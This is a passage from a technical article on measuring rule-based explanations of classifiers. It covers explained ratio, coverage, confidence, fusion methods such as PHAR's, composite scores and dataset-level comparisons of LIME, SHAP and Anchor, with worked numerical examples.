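| Encyclopedia entries | 51.5% | 30.2% | 12.0% | 21.1% |
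| News | 53.4% | 47.2% | 15.4% | 24.7% |
| Movie reviews | 27.7% | 21.2% | 13.0% | 19.8% |

When DeepSeek-R1 was right, its explanations mentioned more of the supporting words and fewer of the contradicting ones. The pattern was the same with the other simple model. Patil doesn't treat this as evidence of faithfulness, because the lists contain the words a different model would use. A check on the news texts found only a modest link between the lists and DeepSeek-R1 itself. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy was 84.8% without the supporting words and 85.4% without randomly chosen ones, but removing the contradicting words raised it to 87.7%.

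The definitions may also explain part of the pattern. As Patil describes the calculation, support is relative to the class that the simple model predicts. Suppose the simple model correctly predicts that a review is positive, but DeepSeek-R1 calls it negative because of the word "boring". An explanation that mentions "boring" gives DeepSeek-R1's actual reason, but the word counts as contradicting. Wrong answers would then have a higher contradicting coverage even if every explanation were faithful.

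Coverage can also count facts. *Precision Is Not Faithfulness* (Santillana, 2026) tested language models on explaining strategic decisions in Formula 1 races, such as when a driver changed tires. Timing data supply a full list of the facts each explanation should contain, such as the laps of the pit stops and the time gained. Precision is the share of a model's claims that the data support, and fact coverage is the share of the listed facts that the model states correctly. The paper combines them as 2 · precision · coverage / (precision + coverage), which is low if either is low. If eight facts are listed and a model makes a single claim that correctly states one of them, it has a precision of 1.00, a coverage of 0.125 and a combined score of 0.22.

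Grok 4.3 was the most precise of six large models in Portuguese, with a precision of 0.89, but it covered only 46% of the relevant facts and ranked last on the combined score. The result doesn't hold in the other two languages.

| Grok 4.3 | Precision | Fact coverage | Combined score | Rank by combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 1st of 6 |
| Spanish | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 2nd of 6 |
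| Portuguese | 0.89 | 0.46 | 0.61 | 6th of 6 |

Its lead in precision in Portuguese was also only 0.001. The general point has more support than this one ranking, because the most precise model didn't have the highest combined score in any of the three languages. In a second test, on weather forecasts, the most precise model again wasn't the most complete. The effect was smaller there, which makes sense because a forecast has fewer facts to leave out.

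Santillana also tried asking the models to state every fact they could support. Average coverage in English fell from 0.60 to 0.47, and Grok's fell from 0.84 to 0.27. Santillana concludes that low coverage isn't just the result of a vague prompt. But such a large drop, where a rise would be expected, means that a coverage figure depends on both the model and the prompt. The drop is also a reason to check the measurement. Santillana reports that failed requests to the claim-extraction program had at one point counted as zero coverage, which reversed a ranking until a new run corrected it.

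These facts describe the race, not the model's reasoning, so even full coverage wouldn't show how a model arrived at its text. Precision can also miss unsupported claims, because the checker recognizes only certain types of claim. One model said a driver's teammate was Verstappen and credited him with a swing in the championship. Neither claim was in the data the model had received, but its precision was still perfect.

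## Explained ratio, the share of cases that get an explanation

Confidence and coverage describe the rules an explainer returns. The explained ratio measures how often it returns one:

> ER = number of cases with a rule / number of all cases

If PHAR obtains rules for 45 of 50 test recordings, the explained ratio is 0.90. A recording without its own rule may still match a rule that PHAR derived for another recording. It then counts toward joint coverage, the share of cases that match at least one rule, but not toward the explained ratio.

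Any explainer could reach a ratio of 1.00 by listing the exact value of every feature of each case, so a high ratio means little unless the rules also have reasonable coverage.

Dembinsky and colleagues call nearly the same quantity "input coverage", a name that is easy to confuse with the share of cases that match a rule. This quantity has received little attention. Of the 41 groups of metrics in their review, only two address whether an explainer covers everything it should, while 18 directly address faithfulness.

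### What counts as a valid result

The review's companion website, run by DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, defines input coverage as the fraction of inputs for which a method provides a valid result. What counts as valid depends on the type of explanation. For a set of rules, at least one rule must match the case, so input coverage is the same as joint coverage. Some papers count only rules for the correct class. For a method that explains by example, there must be an example within a set distance of the case. For methods like LIME, enough of the altered copies must fall into the right classes, because an explainer can't learn what matters from copies that all get the same prediction.

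SHAP can fail to explain a case when too few copies change class. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security*, Warnecke and colleagues (2019) used SHAP to explain why a malware detector classified an Android app as benign, and SHAP gave every feature an attribution of zero. Few features make an app look malicious, so random changes to a benign app almost never change its classification. A program that only checks whether SHAP returned a list would count this app as explained.

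To estimate how common the problem is, the study required at least 5% of each case's altered copies to get the opposite class. The table shows how many cases met this condition in four security systems.

| System | What it detects | Harmless cases that passed | Harmful cases that passed | All cases that failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin+ | Android malware | 24.2% | 97.1% | 66.3% |
| DAMD | Android malware | 5.9% | 94.8% | 44.9% |
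| Mimicus+ | Malicious PDF files | 73.5% | 98.9% | 14.2% |
| VulDeePecker | Vulnerable source code | 90.5% | 99.8% | 7.1% |

The paper's text gives slightly different figures for some of these, but the pattern is the same. The 5% requirement is also lenient, since Warnecke and colleagues consider an even split between the classes to be ideal.

*A Comparative Analysis of DNN-based White-Box Explainable AI Methods in Network Security* (2025) uses a different condition, counting an explanation as valid only if changing the two top-ranked features can change the predicted class. It compares three explainers that calculate attributions from a neural network's internals and therefore always return something, so a count of returned explanations would be 100% for each. For one of them, layer-wise relevance propagation, 100% of the explanations for port scans (probes for open entry points) were valid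 on one dataset and 0% on another.

An explanation that fails this test isn't necessarily wrong. If a model spreads its evidence over 20 features, there may be no two that can change the class, even when the explanation ranks them faithfully. The paper used only two features because the software ran out of memory, and it acknowledges that two were often not enough.

### How PHAR can end without a rule

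PHAR builds rules only from features whose attributions pass its threshold, and sometimes none do. In the invented recording with six time steps, two attributions passed the threshold of 0.30. If another six-step recording had an attribution of 0.20 at every step, none would pass, even though its attributions would add up to 1.20, ignoring signs, compared with 0.89 for the first recording. The threshold therefore makes PHAR less likely to explain predictions that depend on many small contributions.

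A lower threshold lets more features through but makes the rules longer and narrower. Mozolewski and colleagues also mention selecting a fixed number of top features for each case, though they did not test this. It would always leave something to build a rule from, even when all the attributions are negligible.

PHAR may also fail to find a stable interval, meaning a range of values that preserves the prediction, if a recording is so close to the boundary between two classes that its altered copies keep switching class. Sampling from a narrower range makes this less likely, since smaller alterations rarely switch the class. But the resulting intervals are also narrow, so few other recordings match them.

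Fusion can leave a case without a rule even if it had rules before. PHAR's "intersection" method keeps only the features that appear in all of a case's rules, and for each feature it takes the range where the rules overlap. For recording 21, the ECG200 heartbeat, the rules from LIME and SHAP share only time step 22. LIME's range there is 0.20 to 0.93 and SHAP's is 0.15 to 0.97, so the intersection is a single condition, from 0.20 to 0.93. Anchor's rule uses only steps 42 and 51, so the three rules have no feature in common and their intersection has no conditions.

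The "weighted" method is less strict. It keeps a feature if the explainers whose rules include it have more than a chosen share of the total weight. With the three rules' confidences as weights (0.90, 1.00 and 1.00), LIME and SHAP together have 2.00/2.90, or 69%, so the method keeps step 22 at a cutoff of 50%. At a cutoff of 70%, it keeps no features, because none appears in all three rules.

### Empty rules and missing rules

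A missing rule is different from an empty rule, which has no conditions and matches every case. When a rule is missing, there is no claim about the model to evaluate, so confidence and coverage are undefined.

An empty rule from Anchor is informative because it means that no particular feature matters much, whereas an intersection with no conditions left shows only that the explainers have no feature in common. If a program stored that intersection as an empty rule, it would count the case as explained and give the rule the highest possible coverage, so complete disagreement between explainers would improve two of the three scores.

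PHAR's combined score is zero whether a case has an empty rule or no rule, but the explained ratio depends on whether empty rules count as explanations. If 80 of 100 cases have ordinary rules, 12 have empty rules and 8 have none, the ratio is 0.92 if empty rules count and 0.80 if they don't. Reporting all three counts avoids the ambiguity.

### Why pooling explainers raises the ratio

Suppose LIME explains cases 1 to 7 out of ten and SHAP explains cases 4 to 10, so each has an explained ratio of 0.70. If a rule from either explainer is enough, all ten cases are explained. If rules from both are required, at most four cases are explained (cases 4 to 7), and fewer if the two rules for any of those cases share no feature.

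The first result doesn't show that the rules are good. Accepting a rule from either explainer can never lower the ratio, even if the second explainer returns random rules. PHAR's "best" and "union" methods both accept rules from either explainer, so we should expect a higher ratio than a single explainer's. It would be more informative to check whether the rules for cases 8 to 10, which only SHAP explains, are as good as the others.

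The ratio for "intersection" also depends on how the software handles a case with only one rule. If the software counts that rule as agreeing with itself, cases 1 to 3 and 8 to 10 keep their rules, and the ratio can be anywhere from 0.60 to 1.00.

### A fallback that fills the gaps

One of PHAR's fusion methods, "Lasso global", uses a regression to select conditions that matter across the whole dataset. If a case has no rule, the method assigns the most frequent rule for the predicted class. If that class has no rules either, it assigns the most frequent rule overall. The other fusion methods leave out cases without rules.

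With this fallback, the explained ratio is 1.00 if at least one case has a rule. But the only information the fallback uses about a case is its predicted class. Suppose the most frequent rule for "abnormal" requires a value between 0.7 and 2.0 at step 3, and an abnormal recording without a rule has 0.2 there. The fallback then assigns the recording a rule that doesn't apply to it. A rule from the second fallback may also name the wrong class.

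Average confidence and coverage don't show the problem, because PHAR calculates both from all the test cases that match a rule, whichever case the rule is supposed to explain. A stricter count would include a fallback rule only if the case meets the rule's conditions and the class is right. If 70 of 100 cases have their own rules and 12 of the other 30 pass this check, the explained ratio is 0.70 without fallback rules, 0.82 with those that pass, and 1.00 with all of them.

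### Whether an explainer should abstain

Sometimes returning no rule is the most faithful result. An explainer limited to short rules is accurate when it reports "no rule found" for a case like that of the man whose income prediction needed an anchor with nine conditions.

In *Knowing What You Cannot Explain*, Stradiotti, Teso and colleagues (2025) argue that when a model can't explain a prediction satisfactorily, it should withhold the prediction too and leave the decision to a person. One of their reasons is that poor explanations can persuade people to accept wrong predictions.

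The main objection is that missing explanations may be concentrated in the cases where people need them most. In Warnecke and colleagues' results, nearly all harmful cases passed but many harmless ones failed. Analysts mostly investigate alarms, but when malware gets past a detector, they have to explain a "benign" verdict, and that is probably just as hard when the verdict is wrong. Warnecke and colleagues also warn that attackers could create inputs that an explainer can't handle.

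The overall ratio can hide groups of cases that get no explanation. If a model misclassifies 50 of 1,000 recordings and only those 50 lack a rule, the explained ratio is 0.95 overall but zero for the errors. Separate ratios for each class, and for right and wrong predictions, would show the gap.

Stradiotti and colleagues found that a model's uncertainty about its predictions mostly doesn't identify the cases with bad explanations, so existing systems that abstain from uncertain predictions would not reliably filter those cases out. They sorted explanations by the model's confidence in its prediction and measured how often a good explanation ranked above a bad one. Guessing gives 0.50. The result was 0.62 on breast cancer data and 0.58 on income data, but only 0.24 on sleep recordings, where more confident predictions tended to have worse explanations.

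The proposed alternative, REX, is a second classifier that learns to recognize poor explanations from labeled examples. It scored between 0.67 and 0.99 on five datasets, but the labels came partly from the same measures of faithfulness and stability that REX receives as input, which makes the task easier. In a test with people's ratings of explanations for a soccer model, REX scored 0.64 and the model's confidence scored 0.46.

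Using people's ratings also has a drawback, because they partly measure how plausible an explanation seems. People might well have rejected LIME's list with "Posting" and "Host", even though it was faithful. REX would then withhold the prediction, which protects the user, but an auditor would lose the evidence of the classifier's flaw.

### Quality at each share of cases explained

Research on selective prediction, where a model may decline to answer, usually reports a curve instead of a single ratio. Researchers rank the predictions by expected reliability, keep the top 10%, 20% and so on, and plot the error among those kept. The same can be done with explanations. Stradiotti and colleagues, for example, plot the share of poor explanations, both among those shown and among those withheld, as the share withheld rises from 1% to 25%. The best point on the curve depends partly on how many cases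 people have time to handle themselves.

In *Selective Explanations*, Monteiro Paes, Wei and Calmon (2024) draw such curves for fast explainers, which are models trained to predict SHAP's attributions without the usual long calculation. They measure error as the mean squared difference from attributions that took much more computation. They predict which explanations will be poor by training 20 versions of the fast explainer and measuring how much their attributions disagree, or by training a separate model to predict the error. The last column of the table is calculated from the other two.

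| Dataset | Error, all cases | Error, best-rated half | Error, other half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.014 | below 0.003 | above 0.025 |
| News sharing | 0.032 | below 0.025 | above 0.039 |
| Yelp reviews | 0.11 | below 0.07 | above 0.15 |
| Toxic text | 0.032 | below 0.007 | above 0.057 |

Explaining only half the cases would cut the error by more than three quarters on two of the datasets but by much less on the news data. The error is still measured against SHAP, so a low error means the fast explainer closely matches SHAP, even where SHAP is misleading.

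Monteiro Paes and colleagues give each doubtful case a weighted average of the fast explanation and a slower one based on extra runs of the model, so the explained ratio stays at 1.00. Unlike PHAR's fallback, this method uses more information about the case itself. They use "coverage" to mean the share of cases that keep the fast explanation.

In another paper called *Selective Explanations*, Lai and colleagues (2023) use the term for explanations shaped partly by human input. They select what to include in an explanation, not which cases get one, and they acknowledge a fundamental tension between this kind of selection and faithfulness.

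PHAR's results could be plotted in the same way. Suppose an explainer returns rules for ten cases, with confidences of 0.95, 0.95, 0.90, 0.90, 0.90, 0.80, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60 and 0.50. Its average confidence is 0.80 at an explained ratio of 1.00. Another explainer produces the same rules but discards the last five, so its average is 0.92 at a ratio of 0.50. The two have the same average confidence when compared at the same share of cases explained.

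Ranking the rules by their confidence on the test set would make such a curve misleading, because rules that match only their own recording would come first. It would be safer to rank the rules by their confidence on one set of cases, corrected for small counts, and plot their confidence on another set.

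## Averaging over cases and combining the scores

If an explainer returns rules for six of ten cases, each with a confidence of 0.95, its average confidence is 0.95 over the six explained cases, or 0.57 over all ten if each missing rule counts as zero. The choice can change which of two explainers scores higher. A second explainer that returns a rule with a confidence of 0.80 for every case scores lower than the first if missing rules are left out, and higher if they count as zero.

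The average over explained cases describes the rules that users receive. The average that counts unexplained cases as zero describes what users can expect for a random case, but it treats a missing rule like one that is wrong about every matching case.

The two averages differ by a factor of the explained ratio:

> (sum of confidences / explained cases) × (explained cases / all cases) = sum of confidences / all cases

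Mozolewski and colleagues report the product of average confidence and explained ratio as a composite score, which in the example is 0.95 × 0.6 = 0.57. If the average already counts unexplained cases as zeros, multiplying by the ratio penalizes those cases twice and gives 0.57 × 0.6, or about 0.34. Mozolewski and colleagues also report a composite that multiplies average confidence, average coverage and the explained ratio. If both averages include zeros, this composite penalizes unexplained cases three times, so an explained ratio of 0.6 multiplies the score by 0.6³, or about 0.22.

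### Which cases PHAR's averages include

The PHAR paper is unclear about how it treats cases without rules. Mozolewski and colleagues write that they averaged confidence and coverage "over all instances", which suggests that these cases count as zeros. But they also write that every fusion method except Lasso global excludes them.

The results suggest that missing rules did not count as zero. If they had, average confidence could never exceed the explained ratio, because only explained cases would add to the sum, each by at most 1. But the median average confidence is 0.81 for the "intersection" method and the median explained ratio is 0.70. For Lasso global, the medians are 0.66 and 0.47. The composite scores therefore probably penalize a missing rule only once. The published notebook for the fusion results should show which cases each average includes.

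Two figures for Lasso global are also hard to explain. Its explained ratio is 0.47, but should be close to 1.00 because the method has a fallback for cases without rules. The median average length of its rules is 0.80 features, although a rule with any conditions names at least one feature, and Mozolewski and colleagues write that they measured length only for cases with rules. Perhaps the regression discards every condition for many cases, and the resulting empty rules count as unexplained in the ratio but as zeros in the average length. Counting zeros makes an explainer look worse on confidence but better on length, because its rules seem shorter than they are.

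### Weighting rules by the cases they match

An average over cases gives each explained case's rule the same weight, no matter how many cases the rule matches. If nine of an explainer's ten rules match only their own case and have a confidence of 1.00, while the tenth matches 40 cases and has a confidence of 0.60, the average confidence is 0.96. Weighting each rule by the number of cases it matches gives (9 + 24)/49, or 0.67.

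The weighted average is the share of all rule-case matches in which the model agrees with the rule. It is more useful to someone applying a collection of rules to new cases, because broad rules will apply most often. It also gives little weight to rules that match only their own case. However, a single broad rule can dominate it, and a case that matches five rules counts five times.

The unweighted average corresponds to global sufficiency as Dasgupta and colleagues define it. It can still differ from an average over distinct rules. In a decision tree, for example, all cases that end in the same leaf share a rule. Dasgupta and colleagues show that the tree's sufficiency is

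> 1 − Σ (share of cases in the leaf) × (Gini index of the leaf)

where the sum runs over all leaves. The Gini index is the chance that two random cases from the leaf get different predictions from the model. Say 90 of 100 cases end in a leaf where the model always predicts "normal", and the other 10 end in a leaf where it predicts each of two classes half the time. Sufficiency is 1 − (0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.5), or 0.95. A plain average over the two leaves would be (1.0 + 0.5)/2, or 0.75. The same difference can arise in PHAR when the fallback gives one rule to many cases.

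### Multiplying averages and averaging products

A composite can multiply the average scores, or it can multiply the scores of each rule and then average. The results usually differ. Take one rule with a confidence of 1.0 and a coverage of 0.02, and another with a confidence of 0.5 and a coverage of 0.40:

- The product of the averages is 0.75 × 0.21, or 0.158.
- The average of the products is (0.02 + 0.20)/2, or 0.11.

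The difference between them is the covariance of confidence and coverage, which measures whether the two scores rise and fall together:

> average of products = product of averages + covariance

Here the covariance is −0.0475 because the broad rule is less reliable. Confidence and coverage usually trade off this way, so multiplying their averages tends to make a set of rules look better than its individual rules are. Neither rule in the example has both a confidence near 0.75 and a coverage near 0.21.

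The average of the products also equals average coverage times the confidence weighted by matching cases, which is 0.21 × 0.524 here. It therefore gives broad rules more influence than the product of the plain averages does. Readers can't calculate it from a table that lists only average confidence and average coverage, so a paper has to report it separately.

### PHAR's objective

PHAR uses an average of products to choose its settings. The score for case n is

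> M(n) = COV(n) × CONF(n)

and it is zero if the rule is empty or missing. Three penalties can lower it:

- If confidence is below 0.5, PHAR multiplies M by CONF/0.5.
- If coverage is below 0.01, it multiplies M by COV/0.01.
- If the rule names more than ten features, it multiplies M by 10 divided by the number of features.

The objective is the average of M over all cases, so it already accounts for the explained ratio. Mozolewski and colleagues base the limit of ten conditions on the default maximum length in popular rule-mining software and on a 1956 paper by the psychologist George Miller, who put the capacity of short-term memory at about seven items. The limit is soft, since a rule with 20 conditions keeps half its score.

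The table shows the objective applied to the rules for recording 21, the ECG200 heartbeat, and to two rules that PHAR fused with its "union" method.

| Rule | Coverage × confidence | Conditions | Length penalty | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor | 0.18 | 2 | none | 0.180 |
| SHAP | 0.02 | 14 | 10/14 | 0.014 |
| Union of Anchor and SHAP | 0.02 | 16 | 10/16 | 0.013 |
| LIME | 0.02 | 36 | 10/36 | 0.006 |
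| Union of LIME and SHAP | 0.02 | 49 | 10/49 | 0.004 |

Anchor's rule scores about 32 times as high as LIME's. But the "best" method chose LIME's rule based on confidence, even though it has the lowest M of the three originals.

M has a serious weakness of its own. Coverage times confidence is the rule's support, which counts only the matching cases on which the model agrees, so disagreements don't lower it. In a test set of 50 recordings, these rules would score as follows if none had more than ten conditions:

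| Matching cases | Model agrees | Confidence | Coverage | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 9 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| 18 | 9 | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.18 |
| 20 | 12 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.24 |

The rule that is wrong about eight recordings scores higher than the rule that is never wrong. Widening an interval can't lower M as long as confidence stays at 0.5 or above, because the wider interval still covers every case where the model agrees with the rule. A rule with one condition that every recording meets isn't empty, so it doesn't get the zero score given to empty rules, and its M equals the share of cases in its class. PHAR limits this effect by sampling only near the recorded values and by keeping intervals that preserve the prediction, but the objective itself does little to discourage rules that are broad and often wrong.

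The published medians fit this criticism. Lasso global has the lowest average confidence and explained ratio of PHAR's fusion methods but the highest M, at 0.065, because its average coverage is 0.33. "Best" has an average confidence of 0.97 and explains every case, but its M is 0.056. Average confidence times explained ratio is 0.97 for "best" and 0.22 for lasso global. The medians come from partly different datasets, since "best" needs at least two explainers, but the difference in datasets alone is unlikely to account for such a large gap.

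M also gives rare classes almost no weight, because a rule's support can't exceed the share of cases in its class. If the model calls 5% of recordings abnormal, no rule for "abnormal" can have an M above 0.05. Those recordings can then add at most 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.0025, to the average, while the normal recordings can add up to 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.90. An explainer's average would therefore barely fall if it returned no rule for any abnormal recording. Dividing each rule's M by its class's share of cases would give every class the same maximum of 1.

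### Combining ranks instead of values

Ranking the options on each score and averaging the ranks avoids multiplying quantities with different scales. But ranks ignore the size of the differences. For recording 21, the LIME and SHAP rules tie for first on confidence, with a rank of 1.5 each, and Anchor's rule is third. On coverage, Anchor's rule is first and the other two tie at 2.5. All three have an average rank of 2.0, because raising confidence from 0.90 to 1.00 counts as much as raising coverage from 0.02 to 0.20. Adding the number of conditions as a third score breaks the tie in favor of Anchor's rule, which then has an average rank of 1.67, compared with 2.00 for SHAP's and 2.33 for LIME's.

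Average ranks also depend on which other options are in the comparison. Suppose explainer A has a confidence of 0.95 and a coverage of 0.10, and explainer B has 0.90 and 0.15. Both have an average rank of 1.5. Now add explainer C, with 0.92 and 0.05, which is worse than A on both scores. A stays at 1.5, but B drops to 2.0 because C comes between A and B on confidence. The products of confidence and coverage, 0.095 for A and 0.135 for B, are the same with or without C.

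Chatterjee, Colombo and Raimundo (2025), in *Multi-criteria Rank-based Aggregation for Explainable AI*, combine both approaches to merge explanations from LIME, SHAP and Anchor. They work with tabular data rather than time series, and they turn Anchor's rules into attributions, which is the reverse of PHAR's conversion. A feature's importance is the share of cases that fall outside its range in the rule. If only 30% of cases meet the condition on a feature, that feature gets an importance of 0.70. This assumes that narrow conditions concern important features.

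Their method scores each explanation in three ways. Complexity measures how the importance ranks are distributed. Stability is the correlation between a case's attributions before and after they add noise to the data used to fit the explainer. Faithfulness is the correlation between a feature's importance and the change in the model's output when they replace that feature with a neutral value. A procedure called TOPSIS then weights each explainer based on its distance from two imaginary explainers, one with the best value on every score and one with the worst. The final ranking of features comes from a weighted sum in which a feature gets 1 point for first place, 1/4 for second, 1/9 for third and so on.

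Unlike average ranks, TOPSIS takes the size of differences into account. With equal weights for confidence and coverage, it would give Anchor's rule for recording 21 a score of 0.94 out of 1 and the other two 0.06 each. After TOPSIS rescales the scores, the gap in coverage is about 15 times as large as the gap in confidence.

The table shows the average rank of each explanation over ten cases from a German dataset on credit risk, where 1 is best and 4 is worst. The last two columns are calculated from the others.

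| Explanation | Complexity | Stability | Faithfulness | Average | Average with stability counted twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined | 1.6 | 2.4 | 2.1 | 2.03 | 2.13 |
| SHAP | 3.4 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.13 | 1.85 |
| Anchor | 1.7 | 3.9 | 2.5 | 2.70 | 3.00 |
| LIME | 3.3 | 2.5 | 3.4 | 3.07 | 2.93 |

The combined explanation has the best average, but SHAP scores higher if stability counts twice. Chatterjee and colleagues used equal weights because they saw no consensus on better ones, and they call for further study of how to choose the weights. None of the differences in faithfulness on this dataset was statistically significant.

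The complexity score is also doubtful. Its formula depends only on the number of features and the set of ranks, not on which feature has which rank. If no two features tie, the ranks are always 1, 2, 3 and so on, and every explanation of the case gets the same score. Scores for the same case can therefore differ only when features tie. This may explain Anchor's good results, since all the features that Anchor leaves out of a rule tie at zero importance.

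Chatterjee and colleagues mainly wanted the combined explanation never to be the worst on any score. It mostly achieved this, but on one of the five datasets it tied with Anchor for last place on faithfulness, and it came last alone when an alternative replaced TOPSIS. The method of merging ranks mattered even more. In a test on five German cases, the combined explanation ranked 1.4 on average for complexity with the weighted sum, but 4.0, the worst possible, with a method based on pairwise votes between features. A composite score can therefore depend as much on how the results are combined as on how good the explanations are.

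### Reporting the scores separately

Two rules can be compared without a composite score if one dominates the other, meaning it is at least as good on every score and better on at least one. SHAP's rule for recording 21 dominates LIME's because it has the same confidence and coverage with 14 conditions instead of 36. No weighting of these three scores would favor LIME's rule, but "best" returned it because of a tie-break. Neither Anchor's rule nor SHAP's dominates the other, so choosing between them requires deciding how much weight to give confidence.

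Readers can make that decision themselves only if the author reports all the scores separately. Mozolewski's slides describe the rules from SHAP as having "high fidelity", with a median confidence of 94% against 87% for both Anchor and LIME. In the PHAR paper, Anchor has a median coverage of 0.22 against SHAP's 0.13, and a median M of 0.17 against 0.07. A reader who sees only confidence would get a different impression from one who sees only M, though these medians also come from partly different datasets.

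A useful report would give the number of explained cases, the average confidence and coverage over those cases, and the typical number of matching cases. Readers could then calculate the average that counts missing rules as zero. If the report adds a composite score, it should state whether missing rules count as zero and whether the scores are multiplied before or after averaging.

### Averages that hide poor explanations for a subgroup

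An average weights each group of people by its share of the cases, so poor explanations for a small group barely lower it. Suppose explainer A has an average confidence of 0.95 for 900 patients under 80 and 0.50 for 100 patients aged 80 or over, while explainer B has 0.88 and 0.86. A scores higher overall, at 0.905 against 0.878, even though its rules are no better than a coin flip for the older patients. B ranks higher if each explainer is judged by its lowest group average, which is 0.86 for B and 0.50 for A.

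The same thing can happen within one rule. If the model agrees with a rule on 190 of 200 matching patients, the rule's confidence is 0.95. But all ten disagreements may be among the 20 patients over 80, in which case the rule agrees with the model on only half of that group. Averages for each group would not necessarily show this if they used the rule's overall confidence. To find it, an auditor would have to recalculate the rule's confidence for each group, using only the matching patients in that group.

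Studies have found such gaps in practice. *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) examined two types of model and four explainers in finance, healthcare, college admissions and the US justice system. It found significant differences between protected groups, such as those defined by sex or race, in how closely the explanations matched the model. Training methods designed to protect the worst-served groups narrowed the gaps in some settings but not all. *Fairness via Explanation Quality* (Dai, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2022) found that gaps were more likely when the model was complex and highly nonlinear, and with some explainers, including SHAP.

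Explanation quality can also differ between healthy and sick patients. Mozolewski's slides describe a project that compared attributions for heart recordings with the regions that cardiologists had marked on 20 test cases. It used the Dice score, which is 0 if two regions don't overlap and 1 if they are identical. Agreement with cardiologists measures plausibility rather than faithfulness. The best method averaged 0.56, with 0.59 for abnormal recordings and 0.53 for normal ones. The slides attribute the difference to abnormalities being easier to locate than healthy signals, but with only 20 cases it could be due to chance.

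Gaps in scores between groups are easy to miss and hard to measure when the groups are small. If a group has only ten test cases, a few unusual recordings can shift its average a lot, and when there are many groups, the lowest average will often be low by chance. Reporting the number of cases and an interval for each group's average helps distinguish a real gap from noise. A wide interval isn't evidence that a group gets good explanations. Testing more cases from that group would usually narrow the interval.

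## Comparing explanation methods across 43 datasets

Mozolewski and colleagues tested PHAR on 43 datasets from the UCR/UEA archive, a public collection for comparing time-series classifiers. The datasets include heartbeats, insect wingbeats and the outlines of hand bones. In 35 of them, a case has one value per time step. The other eight record several channels at once, so the size of a case varies widely, with 16 values in PenDigits and 7,182 in Cricket.

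They trained the same neural network design on all 43 datasets, with 25 passes through each and no adjustments for individual datasets. Two of its layers detect short patterns in a segment of the series and carry information from one segment to the next. Using one design keeps differences between networks out of the comparison, but the results may not hold for other types of model. The network classified every test case correctly on some datasets but only 30% on Adiac, which contains the outlines of single-celled algae. Low accuracy doesn't count against the rules, because they only have to match the model.

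### Three explainers on unequal sets of datasets

Some runs on long series would have taken too much computing time, so Anchor ran on only 25 of the 43 datasets, LIME on 28 and SHAP on 27. All three methods ran on the same dataset in only ten cases (23.3%). The counts imply that another 17 datasets have rules from LIME and SHAP, 15 from Anchor alone, and one from LIME alone.

Datasets that an explainer couldn't finish don't lower its explained ratio. Anchor's median ratio is 0.98 on the ten shared datasets, but if its 18 missing datasets counted as zero, its average over all 43 would be at most 25/43, or about 0.58.

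The fairest comparisons use only datasets on which both explainers ran. The table gives medians over those datasets for the original rules, before any fusion.

| Datasets | Explainer | Confidence | Coverage | Explained ratio | Features per rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 | LIME | 0.82 | 0.13 | 0.86 | 20.0 |
| 27 | SHAP | 0.92 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 32.0 |
| 10 | Anchor | 0.88 | 0.20 | 0.98 | 1.9 |
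| 10 | LIME | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 13.5 |
| 10 | SHAP | 0.94 | 0.09 | 1.00 | 7.1 |

Mozolewski and colleagues used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test to check whether such differences could be due to chance. For two explainers, the test ranks their differences on each dataset from smallest to largest, ignoring the sign. It then adds up the ranks separately for the datasets where each explainer did better. If SHAP does better by 0.10 and 0.04 on two datasets and worse by 0.01 on a third, the sums are 3 + 2 = 5 and 1. The p-value is the probability of a split at least this uneven if the explainers were equally good.

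*Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets* (Demšar, 2006) recommends the Wilcoxon test for comparing two methods, partly because scores from different datasets may not be comparable, which would make their average meaningless. For example, a confidence of 0.90 means less on a dataset where one class is very common. The Wilcoxon test only assumes that a larger difference matters more than a smaller one, so a single extreme dataset can't dominate the result.

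In the comparison of SHAP and LIME on confidence, the ranks of the 27 datasets add up to 378. An even split would be 189 each, but the smaller sum was 60 (p = 0.001). This is fairly strong evidence that SHAP's rules have higher confidence on datasets like these. The differences in coverage (p = 0.07) and explained ratio (p = 0.06) were not significant at the usual 0.05 level. LIME had the higher median on M, PHAR's penalized product of coverage and confidence (0.033 against 0.026), but that difference was not significant either (p = 0.79).

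SHAP's advantage may be partly due to narrow rules. BeetleFly's test set, for example, has only 10 cases. A rule that matches only the case it explains has a confidence of 1.00 and a coverage of 0.10, which is SHAP's median coverage in the table. The published tables contain only averages, not the number of matching cases behind each confidence score, which would show how much this matters.

Anchor had much shorter rules than LIME and SHAP and a higher M, but it did not differ significantly from either in confidence, coverage or explained ratio. Mozolewski and colleagues conclude that LIME and SHAP perform comparably to Anchor, but ten datasets are too few to establish this. With ten datasets, a difference is significant only if the smaller rank sum is 8 or less, out of a total of 55. The smaller rank sum for coverage was 11 between Anchor and SHAP, even though Anchor's median coverage was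 more than twice SHAP's. They also write that PHAR achieves broader coverage than Anchor, but Anchor had the higher median coverage.

### Six fusion methods

Mozolewski and colleagues then compared six ways of turning a case's rules into a single rule. Best keeps the highest-scoring rule, Union joins all the conditions, Intersection keeps only the shared features, and Weighted keeps the features whose explainers have enough of the total weight. Lasso uses a regression to discard the conditions that contribute least, and Lasso global runs a single regression across all cases.

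The regression chooses weights β that minimize

> Σ (y − Zβ)² + λ · Σ |β|

where y is the predicted class, Z records which conditions each case meets, and λ sets the penalty on large weights. The penalty pushes many weights to zero, and the method drops those conditions. Mozolewski's slides describe the ordinary Lasso version as fitting only the case it explains. But a case meets all the conditions of its own rules, so a regression on that case alone could not tell useful conditions from useless ones. Either the software also uses other cases, or its choice of conditions is largely arbitrary.

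The Lasso methods and Weighted can process rules from a single explainer, so they ran on all 43 datasets. Best, Union and Intersection need at least two explainers, so they ran on 27. The table shows how the medians changed from the original rules to the fused ones. An asterisk marks a difference with p below 0.05 in the Wilcoxon test. The starting values vary because the comparisons include different datasets.

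| Method | Confidence | Coverage | Explained ratio | Features per rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
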